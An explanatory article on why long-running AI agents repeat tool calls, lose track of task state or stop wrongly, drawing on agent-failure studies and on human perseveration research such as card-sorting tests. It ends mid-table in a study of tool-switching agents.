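# Why long-running AI agents repeat themselves and lose track of their tasks

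## What does it mean for an agent to repeat itself or lose its place?

An AI agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. Each time, the model names an action, the program carries it out, and the result goes into the model's next input. Agents now repair software, search the web and operate desktop applications, sometimes for hours in a single run. Long runs go wrong in ways that short ones seldom do. An agent may repeat a search whose answer it already has, redo a step it finished earlier, drift from its goal, or stop with the job half done. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses the term "horizon gap" for this shortfall, in which a model may handle any single step well but the system built on it may still fail to complete a long job dependably.

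### One cycle of an agent's work

Suppose a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), the request first goes to the harness, the ordinary software around the model. The harness builds one long text, called the prompt, from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note of the current folder and the user's request, then sends it to the model.

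The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a tool with particular arguments. Here it outputs a tool call containing a shell command that prints the README. The model cannot run the command itself, so the harness runs it, appends both the call and the resulting text (the observation) to the old prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This loop may run through hundreds of tool calls before the model produces a message with no tool call, such as a note that the diagram is in place. The harness treats that message as the end of the work and returns control to the user.

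The model itself doesn't change between calls, so the fiftieth call differs from the first only in the input that the harness supplies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the company's interface "stateless" because the developer sends the full conversation every time. That conversation can include replies that the developer wrote by hand and presented as the model's own. Anthropic is also testing a feature that keeps a conversation on its servers for a few minutes, so the developer doesn't have to resend old text, but the model still depends on that text as input. Codex also passes back encrypted records of the model's earlier reasoning, which the model receives as more input.

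An agent's past actions are therefore reflected in both the history, which is the ordered record of tool calls and observations, and the state of the world. For example, an edited README stays edited whether or not the prompt mentions the edit. An agent can lose its place whenever the history doesn't match the state of the world.

### Windows, summaries, notes and the state of the task

Every model has a context window, the most text it can handle in one call. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's current models take up to a million tokens and some older ones 200,000. Instructions, tool descriptions, every earlier tool result and the new output all count toward the limit. If the input alone is too long, the server rejects the request. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect known as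 context rot, so problems can start well before that point.

The usual remedy for a history that has grown too long is compaction. The harness, or the provider's server, replaces the older part of the history with a shorter summary, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* notes that the most recent turns can stay word for word. A long run may need this many times. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, write the procedure as a recursion. Let $z_t$ be the text the model sees at step $t$, $a_t$ its action, $o_t$ the observation, $B$ the length limit and $C$ the summariser. The harness first appends the new step, giving $\bar z_{t+1} = z_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$, and then sets

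$$z_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \bar z_{t+1} & \text{if } |\bar z_{t+1}| \le B,\\ C(\bar z_{t+1}; B) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The formula applies $C$ to $\bar z_{t+1}$, which contains the previous summary but not the original record it replaced. If the first summary leaves out a file name, later summaries will lack it too, unless the agent looks it up again. A context reset goes further by starting a new model call with an empty history and a written handover.

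External memory is text that the system keeps outside the window, in notes, files or a database. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a notes file where the model records build commands and past mistakes. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of this file at the start of each session. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that moves bulky old observations into storage, replaces each with a short stub, and gives the model a tool for fetching the originals. In both designs, the stored text affects the model only when it is copied back into the window.

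All this machinery exists to preserve the task state. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the requirements to satisfy, the actions already completed, the artifacts produced and the facts discovered along the way. A history is a log, and unless the task state is stored separately, the model has to work it out from the log again at every call. For example, a log of forty file reads may contain no record that two requirements remain open.

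People often run together three properties that Chen, Wang and Qu take care to separate. The horizon belongs to the task: it is the number of dependent steps the task needs. Context length belongs to the model. Memory belongs to the whole system, and is a question of whether information from one step or session is still available at a later one. Each can vary without the others. A harness that summarises aggressively can carry a task of many steps through a small window, and a model with an enormous window may begin every session knowing nothing of the last. (The "time horizon" common in news about AI progress is something else again: the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes at a fixed rate of success.)

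### The server that nobody marked

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes an excerpt from a real run that clearly shows a small failure. The agent was Qwen3-8B, a small open model, working in CodeGym, a benchmark that turns ordinary coding problems into tasks an agent solves through tool calls. It had to count the clusters of online servers on a grid. One tool finds an online server the agent has not yet visited, and another marks a server as visited. The natural procedure is to find a server, mark it, trace and mark its neighbours, add one to the count, and search again.

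After thirteen turns of the run had been summarized, the agent searched from row 3, column 0, and the tool returned the server at 3,0. The agent did useful work for some turns, then ran the same search twice more and got the same result both times. The search could only return 3,0 because the agent had never marked that server. The repetition ended when the agent marked it later in the run.

The harness in these experiments keeps the six most recent messages word for word. The third search directly followed the second, so the model almost certainly had the second answer in its input when it ran the third search. It is harder to tell whether the first answer was still there.

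### An exact test for a loop

Chen, Singh and colleagues count a step as a loop when the agent repeats an earlier tool call with the same arguments and receives the same observation. Formally, each step has a signature $x_t = (\kappa(a_t), o_t)$, where $\kappa$ irons out differences in spacing and in the order of arguments. Step $t$ is a loop if $x_t = x_i$ for some earlier step $i$, and the observations must agree to the last byte. The two calls need not be neighbours. In the server run, the first search passes as new and the other two are loops. (Programmers also call the agent's whole cycle a loop. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, point out that looping in that sense is normal, and becomes a fault only when no effective limit applies to it.)

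Other sources count repetition differently, which matters when comparing their figures. OpenHands, an open-source agent platform, flags an agent as stuck once the same action has produced the same observation four times (*Agent Stuck Detector*). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) requires three or more consecutive turns with the same tool and arguments, whatever the tool returns. Neither rule would flag the server excerpt, where the search ran three times in all but only twice in a row.

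The exact test misses some repetition. An agent can change a search term slightly and get the same page, or use one tool to find a fact that another has already supplied. Chen, Singh and colleagues deliberately left out such near-duplicates because, in runs with the full history, they were more common in solved tasks than in failed ones, which suggests they were part of ordinary probing. OpenRouter, a company that sells access to many models, warns in its documentation, *Doom loop detection*, that calls that each carry a new timestamp never match, and that text detection misses an idea the model keeps rephrasing.

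Cycles of several steps are even harder to detect. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) had language models solve a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle whose four moving parts block one another in a hidden pattern. A model would try part A, then B, then C, and later repeat the sequence. Each observation includes the positions of all the parts, so the second push on A can return different text from the first, and a test that compares single steps may miss the repetition. Zenkri and Brock therefore looked for any sequence of at least three actions that occurred twice in a trial.

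### Other ways to lose the thread

Refetching means asking again for information the agent once had and can no longer see or use. It overlaps with looping. If compaction has removed a file's contents from the window and the agent reads the file again, the exact test counts this as a loop because the history already holds that observation. The repeated read adds no new information to the run as a whole, but it does add information to the model's current input. To account for this, Chen, Singh and colleagues also keep a separate count of repeats whose earlier call was still in the window.

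Redoing a finished step can do more harm than a wasted search, because the step may change something. An agent that submits the same order twice buys the item twice. The second submission may well return a new order number, and the exact test would then miss the repetition.

Agents also fail to stop at the right moment. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* quotes an agent that announced it was giving up because the system did not respond to tool calls, then announced it again in the same words. *RADAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for processing genetic sequencing data, reports an open model that repeated a tool call when it should have finished. Stopping too early is the opposite error, and the basic cycle does little to prevent it because the work ends when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the work is complete. Ma and colleagues add that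 if an agent wrongly judges one part of a job complete, that judgement can enter the record as fact and become a premise for the next part.

Drift is a gradual departure from the user's goal or constraints. It doesn't involve repetition, since every tool call may be new and each step may make sense on its own. Ma and colleagues attribute drift to early errors that distort later choices, and they list it separately from context rot and from loss of the task state. Detecting it requires someone to compare the agent's actions with the original request, because comparing tool calls with each other won't reveal it.

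### Repetition that does useful work

Much repetition is good practice. An agent waiting for a long job has to keep checking whether it has finished, which programmers call polling. Retrying a request that failed because a server was overloaded may succeed a minute later. The agent should also rerun a program's tests after each edit, using the same command every time.

The exact test doesn't count most of this as looping, because the observation usually changes. In the compacted runs of Qwen3-8B, about three in ten repeated calls returned something new. But the test depends on the call's result, which the agent doesn't have when it makes the call. A second poll that returns "still running" counts as a loop, even though it shows that the job was still running a minute later. So does a reasonable retry against a server that is still down. This should hardly matter in CodeGym, where the grid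 presumably changes only when the agent changes it. On live systems, the test will somewhat overcount loops. The transcript alone cannot always show whether a repeated call is a loop, and OpenRouter lets developers relax its detector for a tool they know repeats harmlessly.

### Three candidate causes

Context limits are the most obvious possible explanation for these errors. The text the agent needs may have left the context window, or the window may hold so much text that the model no longer uses the right part. If the text has left, a larger window should prevent most loops, and any that remain should involve calls the model can no longer see. If the window holds too much, a larger one could make the errors worse.

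A second explanation is that the agent's memory is poorly designed. The facts it needs would fit in the context window, but the harness keeps other facts instead, distorts the needed ones in a summary, or stores them where the model never retrieves them. If so, changing what the summary or notes preserve should change the failure rate, even with the same model and window.

According to the planning account, the model has an adequate record in its input but still picks the wrong next step or fails to identify which step is missing. If so, failures should persist even when the input contains the full history. Better notes should help little, while a different model, further training or an explicit plan should help more.

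The server run partly fits each account. The first search may have dropped out of the context window before the second. The summary may have recorded that the agent found a server but not that it still had to mark the server. But the third search came straight after an answer that the model could almost certainly see, so a planning failure seems the most likely cause of that step. One excerpt from one small model isn't enough evidence to conclude more.

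Experiments can distinguish memory faults from planning faults if they change one thing at a time, though even careful designs leave some overlap. Fan and colleagues kept the agent's cycle fixed and varied the planning aid and the treatment of old history separately. They tested the treatment of history at four window sizes from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Min and colleagues compared agents' behaviour with and without compaction from the same point in a run. The changes they found could have come from information the summary omitted, progress it distorted, or information it kept but the agent failed to use. They acknowledge that their experiments do not fully separate these causes. The first two would be faults of memory design, while the third is closer to a planning fault.

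## How often does this happen, and does it make runs fail?

Most benchmarks record whether an agent finished its task but little about what it did along the way. To learn how often agents repeat themselves or lose track of their tasks, researchers have to label the transcripts. Several groups have done this, and all of them found repetition. It is less clear how much harm repetition does, because agents also repeat themselves in runs that succeed.

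### Running out of turns in 2023

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including a Linux terminal, a web shop and a simulated household. The most common reason for an unfinished run was "task limit exceeded", which accounted for 24.9% of outcomes for commercial models and 36.9% for open ones. That label covered both agents that used up their turns and agents that produced the same output for many turns, so these figures don't measure repetition alone. In the lateral thinking puzzles, 82.5% of runs ended this way, but the agent in that environment asks yes-or-no questions until it solves the puzzle or runs out of rounds, so using every round may only mean that the puzzle was hard.

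One household transcript shows a clear loop. GPT-3.5-turbo had to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. It opened cabinet 1, found a cloth, closed the cabinet and tried to examine cabinet 2. The environment returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed, presumably because the agent had not walked over to cabinet 2. The agent then opened cabinet 1, found the cloth again, and repeated the cycle several more times. Its plan was reasonable, but it never identified why the second step kept failing. GPT-4, given the same task, walked to each cabinet in turn and eventually found the soap on the countertop.

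### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Cemri and Pan (2025) and their colleagues studied systems in which several agents work together, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They used grounded theory, a method from social science in which researchers read the material first and draw their categories from it. Expert annotators worked through 150 transcripts and checked their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two people would reach by chance:

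$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which the two agree and $p_e$ the share expected by chance, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing. The annotators reached 0.88. Their list, called MAST, has fourteen failure modes in three groups: faults of system design, misalignment between agents, and faults in checking the work. These are the modes closest to losing one's place, with their shares in the current version of the paper:

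| Failure mode | Share of labelled failures |
|---|---|
| Step repetition | 15.7% |
| Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% |
| Task derailment | 7.4% |
| Premature termination | 6.2% |
| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% |

Step repetition is the most common of the fourteen failure types, making up 15.7% of the failures that the researchers labelled. The fourteen shares add up to 100%, so this figure doesn't measure how many runs contained a repeated step.

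Loss of history is far rarer, which seems to count against memory as the main culprit. I wouldn't lean on that comparison, though.

A repeated step is easy to spot in a transcript, but it takes further checking to tell whether the earlier result had dropped out of the model's input. Some cases counted as repetition may therefore be cases of lost history.

The shares also depend on which revision is cited and on the kind of system. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3% for the three groups from an earlier revision, while the current one has 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), step repetition, lost history and conversation reset all require agents that share one process and have no counterpart in teams whose members each keep a private context.

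### Making tasks longer on purpose

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduces HORIZON, a benchmark that tests whether agents fail more often on longer tasks. MAST classifies failures but doesn't test this. HORIZON measures a task's length by its intrinsic horizon $H^*$, the fewest effective actions a perfect agent would need. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight. By this measure, a simple task is still short even if an agent spends fifty actions on it because it keeps failing at the same point.

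They lengthened tasks in two ways. Depth extension inserts extra steps that no agent can skip, such as another permission check in a terminal task or another filter in a database query. Breadth extension joins several separate tasks into one job. With $s$ as the level of extension, the horizons are

$$H^*_{\text{depth}}(s) = H^*_{\text{base}} + \Delta(s), \qquad H^*_{\text{breadth}}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{s} H^*_i + \varepsilon(s)$$

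where $\Delta(s)$ grows with each level and $\varepsilon(s)$ is the extra work of switching between subtasks and checking that one hasn't disturbed another. For the web and terminal domains, Wang and colleagues began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved, so that the short versions were known to be within reach. This choice builds in a little of the later decline, since a model may solve a task once by luck.

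GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet made 3,132 runs: 2,146 in the terminal, 767 on the web, 135 with simulated robot arms and 84 on databases. They succeeded in 36.3% of them. As tasks got longer, success rates stayed level or fell slightly at first, then dropped sharply, at a different point in each domain. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7% as length increased, and Claude 4 Sonnet's fell from 96% to 26%, 11% and then 4%. Some of this drop would occur just because small errors at each step compound.

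### What the labels can bear

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven categories, drawn from earlier studies and a method engineers use to list the ways a product can fail.

| Category | An example from the paper |
|---|---|
| Environment | After a slow page load, the agent acts on the wrong user's profile |
| Instruction | Told to change all files except the user's own, the agent changes everything |
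| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| History error accumulation | After a click fails, the agent repeats it for several steps |
| False assumption | The agent fills in a form with an invented name and email address |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent chooses "new only", then later adds a renewed item to the cart |
| Memory limitation | Earlier figures drop out because the history has outgrown the window |

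The last two rows distinguish between information that is still in the context window but no longer affects the agent's choices and information that has left the window. In machine learning, "catastrophic forgetting" usually means that new training has erased an old skill, which is not what happens here.

A language model did most of the labelling. Two experts first labelled 40 failed runs independently and reached a kappa of 0.61. The model's labels then agreed with those of one human annotator on 40 runs at 0.84, but this measures only how well the model reproduced one person's reading. Given how much the two experts differed, another expert might well have labelled some planning errors as memory failures, or the reverse.

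Planning errors came out on top for both models, with 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude 4 Sonnet's. Memory limitation accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's, which more often stumbled over the environment (32.5%). (Some captions call the models GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet while giving the same counts.)

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their data are better evidence that planning errors are prominent than that the mix of failures shifts, because they break failures down by domain and model but not by task length. They also name catastrophic forgetting as a dominant bottleneck, but it looks minor in their figures. Forgetting and false assumptions together make up 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's. Adding memory limitation brings the totals to 20.8% and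 6.6%. These totals imply that the three categories cover about 15% of all failures, whereas the main text gives 27.5%.

The robot domain exaggerates the role of planning errors for a different reason. The model wrote out its whole list of movements before the simulator carried them out, so the model had few opportunities to fail at anything except planning. Planning errors account for 94.9% of the failures in this domain.

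In HORIZON, repeating a failed action belongs under "history error accumulation", which accounts for 0.1% of failures in terminal tasks and none elsewhere. MAST's figure for step repetition was 15.7%. That gap is probably too large to come from differences between the agents. More likely, MAST's annotators labelled the visible behaviour, while HORIZON's judge looked for the immediate cause of each failure and classified many loops as planning or environment errors.

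Two illustrative traces would look much the same to someone watching the screen, but Wang and colleagues classify the failures differently. In the first, an agent on a shopping site has to report the total of its latest cancelled order. It reads the figure, $365.42, says it will report it after visiting the Video Games page, and then wanders between pages until it reaches the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues call this history error accumulation. In the second, an agent reads the same total, leaves the page, and goes back to look for the order again. They attribute this to the agent losing the figure from its working memory.

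### Repetition in runs that succeed

Runs with heavy repetition usually fail. In *Stop Going in Circles*, a paper from November 2026, a model called Jev-1.13.0 picked the right tool in all 200 single-step test cases. For multi-step tasks, the paper counts a step as repeated when the agent has already taken the same action in the same state at least twice.

| Environment | Tasks with repeated steps | Of those, failed |
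|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 44 of 134 | 30 (68%) |
| MapReader | 64 of 100 | 61 (95%) |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 44 (86%) |

Fourteen of the household tasks succeeded despite the repetition, so the paper treats a repeat as a sign that the agent may need help, not as proof of failure.

In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker link between repetition and failure. Their agents investigated simulated cloud outages, using alerts and logs to find the faulty component, and the researchers labelled the transcripts with MAST's categories. With Gemini 3 Flash, step repetition appeared in 59% of failed runs and 71% of successful ones. Finding a repeated step in one of these runs therefore multiplies the odds of failure by $0.59/0.71 \approx 0.83$, making failure slightly less likely. Incorrect verification, where the agent checks its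 answer and wrongly approves it, appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, so it multiplies the odds by about 4.7. Part of that gap is to be expected, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has nearly always approved it first.

(Jha and colleagues also print overall shares for the fourteen modes, and these match MAST's published figures to the decimal. They can't count as a second measurement. The comparison of successful with failed runs is separate.)

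Jha and colleagues suggest that some of the extra repetition in successful runs is a natural part of exploring. But in the same appendix they report no productive re-analysis of data, and the vast majority of repeated tool calls were failed calls that the agent retried without correcting them. Run length may explain the pattern better. Many of their agents failed because they never fetched the evidence they needed, and an agent that gives up early has fewer chances to repeat a call. A thorough agent makes more calls, so it can fail and retry some of them and still reach the right answer.

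The two studies also count different things. A run can get the MAST label for a single repeated step, whereas *Stop Going in Circles* starts counting at the third identical attempt. A dozen wasted retries may well make a run fail even if one is harmless.

### Hard tasks produce both

Looping and failure could be strongly associated without either causing the other. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which examines data-analysis agents with and without compaction, reports that GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks of one to three steps and in 70% on tasks of eleven or more. The length of a baseline run on the same task predicted whether a new run would loop, with an AUC of 0.79. AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen looping run above a randomly chosen loop-free one. The amount of computation the task needed had an AUC of 0.76, while the baseline agent's habits had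 an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

A made-up example shows how far this could mislead. Take equal numbers of short and long tasks, with GPT-5.5's loop rates for each. Suppose that short tasks fail 10% of the time and long ones 60%, whether or not the agent loops. Then

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{loop}) = \frac{0.22 \times 0.10 + 0.70 \times 0.60}{0.22 + 0.70} \approx 0.48$$

$$P(\text{fail} \mid \text{no loop}) = \frac{0.78 \times 0.10 + 0.30 \times 0.60}{0.78 + 0.30} \approx 0.24$$

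In this example, runs that loop fail twice as often as runs that don't, even though looping causes none of the failures. To show that looping does cause failures, a researcher would have to compare looping and non-looping runs of the same task or, better, prevent the repeats and see whether more runs succeed.

Repetition can make a run fail by using up a limited step budget. The shopping agent had its answer but ran out of steps before giving it. If the harness allows more steps than the task could need, the same repetition wastes time and money but leaves the agent a chance to recover. Repeated calls also fill the context window, which may cause problems later even when the step limit is generous.

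For much of the rest, repetition looks more like a symptom, and the underlying fault can vary. *Same Context, Different Agents* separates agents that tended to answer too soon from those that tended to stop early. In the first group, 81% of repeated actions re-checked a result that the agent still had. In the second, only 14% did, and the agents were mostly retrieving information that had been lost when their history was rewritten. A supervisor who saw only the number of repeats could not tell whether an agent had a memory problem or was checking its work.

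### How far this applies to the strongest models

Much of the detailed evidence on loops comes from small or open models. In their DeLoop experiments, Chen and colleagues measured a loop rate of 29.0% for Qwen3-8B with its full history in view, but that model is tiny by commercial standards. Two of the three models that Jha and colleagues compared most closely, GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2, are larger but also open. HORIZON used two commercial models, but both date from 2025 and one of them, GPT-5-mini, is small.

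Stronger models seem to repeat themselves less on the same work. Jha and colleagues counted 86 instances of step repetition for GPT-OSS-120B and 36 for Gemini 3 Flash, which was also much better at finding faults. But GPT-5.5's 70% on longer tasks shows that looping isn't confined to weak models. Eleven steps is also short compared with a run of several hours.

None of the loop counts above covers the strongest models of late 2026 on runs lasting many hours, and the rates for Qwen3-8B are a poor guide to what those models do. A survey of long-horizon work by Chen and colleagues describes a roughly exponential rise in the time horizon of frontier models, but that measure counts only finished tasks. An agent that repeats a third of its calls and still finishes counts the same as one that repeats none, so the rise could reflect less looping or better recovery from it.

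## Is it like perseveration in people?

In psychology, perseveration means continuing or repeating a response after it is no longer appropriate. The agent that kept opening the same kitchen cabinet looks like a clear example. Several research groups have given language models the tests that psychologists designed for people. These tests are useful because they score repetition separately from losing one's place.

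### A rule that changes without warning

The best-known test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Grant and Berg devised in 1948 to study abstract reasoning and people's responses to changing conditions, according to Nyhus and Barcelo (2009). Kolb (2022) describes the procedure in *Brenda Milner*. Four cards in front of the participant show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles, respectively. The participant matches each card from a deck of 128 to one of the four, by colour, shape or number. The examiner never names the rule and answers only "correct" or "incorrect". After ten correct cards in a row, the examiner changes the rule without saying so. The test ends when the participant has completed six rules or used up the deck.

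Participants make two characteristic errors. They perseverate when they keep sorting by colour after it stops being correct. They lose set when they sort correctly several times in a row and then abandon a rule that still works. An agent's repeated, useless search looks like perseveration, and its drift from an instruction it had been following looks like loss of set.

In *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior brain damage*, Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000) counted a loss of set whenever an error followed at least three correct cards. They measured perseveration in two ways, counting wrong cards that matched the previous rule and exact repeats of the wrong response just given. If shape is the rule and a participant sorts by shape once and then by number three times, the last two cards are exact repeats. This second measure is close to the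 exact test for a loop in an agent's history. But the examiner has just told the card sorter that the response was wrong, while an agent whose search returns the same server again gets no such feedback.

### Patients who know the rules and still fail

The neuropsychologist Brenda Milner, whose results began to appear in 1963, gave the test to patients before and after surgeons removed brain tissue to treat epilepsy and other disorders. Kolb reproduces her averages:

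| Area removed | Rules completed, before and after | Total errors, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal (upper outer part of the frontal lobe) | 3.3, then 1.4 | 54.9, then 73.2 |
| Orbitofrontal (above the eyes) and temporal | 5.3, then 4.9 | 24.7, then 27.6 |
| Posterior cortex | 4.5, then 4.6 | 39.8, then 31.0 |

Only the dorsolateral group got much worse. Frontal patients had normal IQs, so general intelligence couldn't explain the result. In a maze task, they also broke the movement rules far more often than other patients did.

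Stuss and colleagues tested 46 patients, 35 of them with frontal damage, and found that perseveration and set loss did not always occur together. Patients with damage to the upper middle part of the frontal lobes perseverated most. Patients with damage to the lower middle part did about as well as healthy people on the standard test. But once the examiner told them the three possible rules, their average number of set losses rose from 1.7 to 2.6, even though they sorted half as many cards. Stuss and colleagues suggest that the extra information may have made these patients reflect on something they had been doing automatically.

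Many patients named the three sorting categories without help and still failed. Knowing the categories isn't quite the same as knowing which one applies, but Stuss and colleagues concluded that most of their frontal patients had trouble using knowledge rather than acquiring it. Telling patients the categories did little for the groups that perseverated. In a further round, the examiner also announced each rule change, but not the new rule. The worst-affected groups then completed more than twice as many rules as before, though they still did worse than the other patients.

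Card sorting captures only one kind of perseveration. A taxonomy from 1984 has three:

- Stuck-in-set perseveration is keeping to a category or approach that no longer fits. It goes with frontal damage.
- Recurrent perseveration is giving an earlier response to a later prompt, as when a patient correctly names a key and then calls the next object a key too. It goes with damage towards the back of the left hemisphere.
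- Continuous perseveration is carrying on with an action without a break, such as drawing loop after loop. The underlying fault is in the control of movement.

GPT-3.5-turbo's cycling through cabinets looks most like stuck-in-set perseveration, since the agent kept to a plan that kept failing. When an agent repeatedly announces that it is giving up, the behavior looks more like continuous perseveration. A count of repeated actions would not distinguish the two.

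### Losing one's place in a few seconds

Healthy people lose their place too. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had 300 students repeatedly perform seven steps in a fixed order, using the word UNRAVEL to remember it. At U, the student judged whether a character was underlined or italic; at N, whether a letter was near to or far from the start of the alphabet; and at R, whether a character was red or yellow. Each response key belonged to only one step, so every keypress showed which step the student thought came next.

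About every six steps, the screen switched to a box where the student had to type a few characters before resuming. After typing four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average, students chose the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% in uninterrupted work. Typing two letters took 2.8 seconds and raised the rate from 2.0% to 4.3%. By the second step after an interruption, the error rate was back to normal.

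The interruptions didn't make students any worse at the judgements themselves, which suggests that they disturbed the students' sense of where they were and left attention in general intact. Straight after an interruption, students were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one. In uninterrupted work, skips were more common. (With the shorter interruptions, the excess of repeats was too small to be reliable.)

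Fading memory can't be the whole explanation, because a 2.8-second interruption lasts about as long as one ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attention to one step normally activates what comes next, and that an interruption breaks this chain by moving attention elsewhere.

The closest equivalent for an agent is probably compaction or a context reset, because the students had no written record of their last step. An agent with its full history still has its last tool call in the input, however long the pause. But agents also repeat calls whose results are still in their context, so a missing record can't explain every repeat.

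### Card sorting for language models

Two results from the spring of 2025 seem to contradict each other. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) gave a text version of card sorting to six open models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each model sorted 102 cards under 30 wordings of the prompt, which gave an example of every rule and warned that the rule would change. The models got between 27% and 44% of the cards right, while people usually get 70% to 80%. Picking one of the three rules at random for each card would get about a third right.

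In five of the six models, perseverative errors were at least as common as correct answers. The errors also didn't become rarer as the models got more feedback on the new rule, whereas people typically work out a new rule in about two cards.

A month later, Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025) reported in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* that GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match or beat people, but only when the prompt let them reason step by step. When they reasoned this way from text descriptions of the cards, the models completed an average of 4.6 to 5.0 rules in 64 cards, compared with 4.7 for 30 healthy adults. When they had to answer at once, they completed 0.3 to 0.5.

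Memorised examples of a famous test probably don't explain the high scores. Hao and colleagues also disguised the test as a survey of alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers, and the results were much the same.

De Langis and colleagues had deliberately ruled out step-by-step reasoning because the human tests call for quick answers. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. A single model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, went from 0.5 rules to 5.0 once it could reason, so the gap between the studies needn't come from using different models. Agents today usually reason before they act, so the higher scores are the better guide to what they can do.

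Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten newer models and 11 people. They scored each completed rule as

$$S_i = \frac{c}{g_i}$$

where $c = 5$ is the run of correct cards needed to complete a rule and $g_i$ is the number of cards the participant used. Someone who needs ten cards scores 0.5 for that rule, and an unfinished rule scores zero. The human average was 0.78 without a record of earlier moves, and the best models matched or beat people when the cards came as text.

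Pictures were harder. On picture cards, the weaker models made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. Sometimes they stopped following it, which is called loss of set, and sometimes they went back to a rule that feedback had already excluded.

In another of their tests, participants must find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes they have already found empty. On the hard picture version, people scored 0.88 from memory and did almost perfectly with a record of their moves. Every model had a record of its own moves, yet several scored close to zero. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models have trouble using the state of the task even when it is given to them, whereas people have trouble remembering it.

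That conclusion fits the third search in the server run, which came right after the same answer. But the picture results are weaker support for it than they look, because much of the difficulty may lie in reading pictures. Adding a text description to the pictures raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99, although the text contained no new information. Keeping running notes on the current guess and the feedback helped somewhat with card sorting, but the clearest gain, on hard picture cards, just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.052$).

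### Tools that silently stop working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) moved the changing rule into an agent's ordinary work. The agents ran in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. On each turn, a simulated user asked for something like a 75-minute meeting between Hiroshi and Lena on Tuesday morning. To find a free slot, the agent had three groups of five tools, which all took the same inputs and had neutral descriptions. Only one group worked at a time, and the others returned a failure with no explanation.

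Group A worked for the first 15 turns and group B for the next 25. Ye saved the session and continued it in three branches. In one, A worked again; in another, B kept working; and in the third, C worked for the first time. After turn 65, the two branches in which the working group had changed each split three ways again. Each start therefore had nine endpoints, three at turn 65 and six at turn 90. Ye repeated this 16 times for each of four models. The branches in which nothing changed served as controls, showing what the same agent with the same past does when it has nothing to adapt to.

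No run came near the length at which Hermes compacts the history, so every earlier success and failure was still in the model's input. Lost text therefore can't explain the results.

Ye's main measure multiplies the agent's record after each change:

$$\Phi = \prod_{k=1}^{K} s_k$$

Here $s_k$ is the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group after change $k$. Ye calls $\Phi$ set-shifting accuracy, but a low value can be misleading. An agent that calls one working tool and one broken tool on every turn has $s_k = 0.5$ throughout. After three changes its accuracy is $0.5^3 = 0.125$, even if it has completed every request. Ye therefore also recorded how often the agent missed the working group altogether and how often it completed the request. These are the figures for the change from B to C, a group that had never worked before:

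| Model | Calls to the working group | Turns that missed it entirely | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (six runs) | 34% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5.5 | 25% | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40% | 34% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 17% | 39% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 23% | 57% | 39% |

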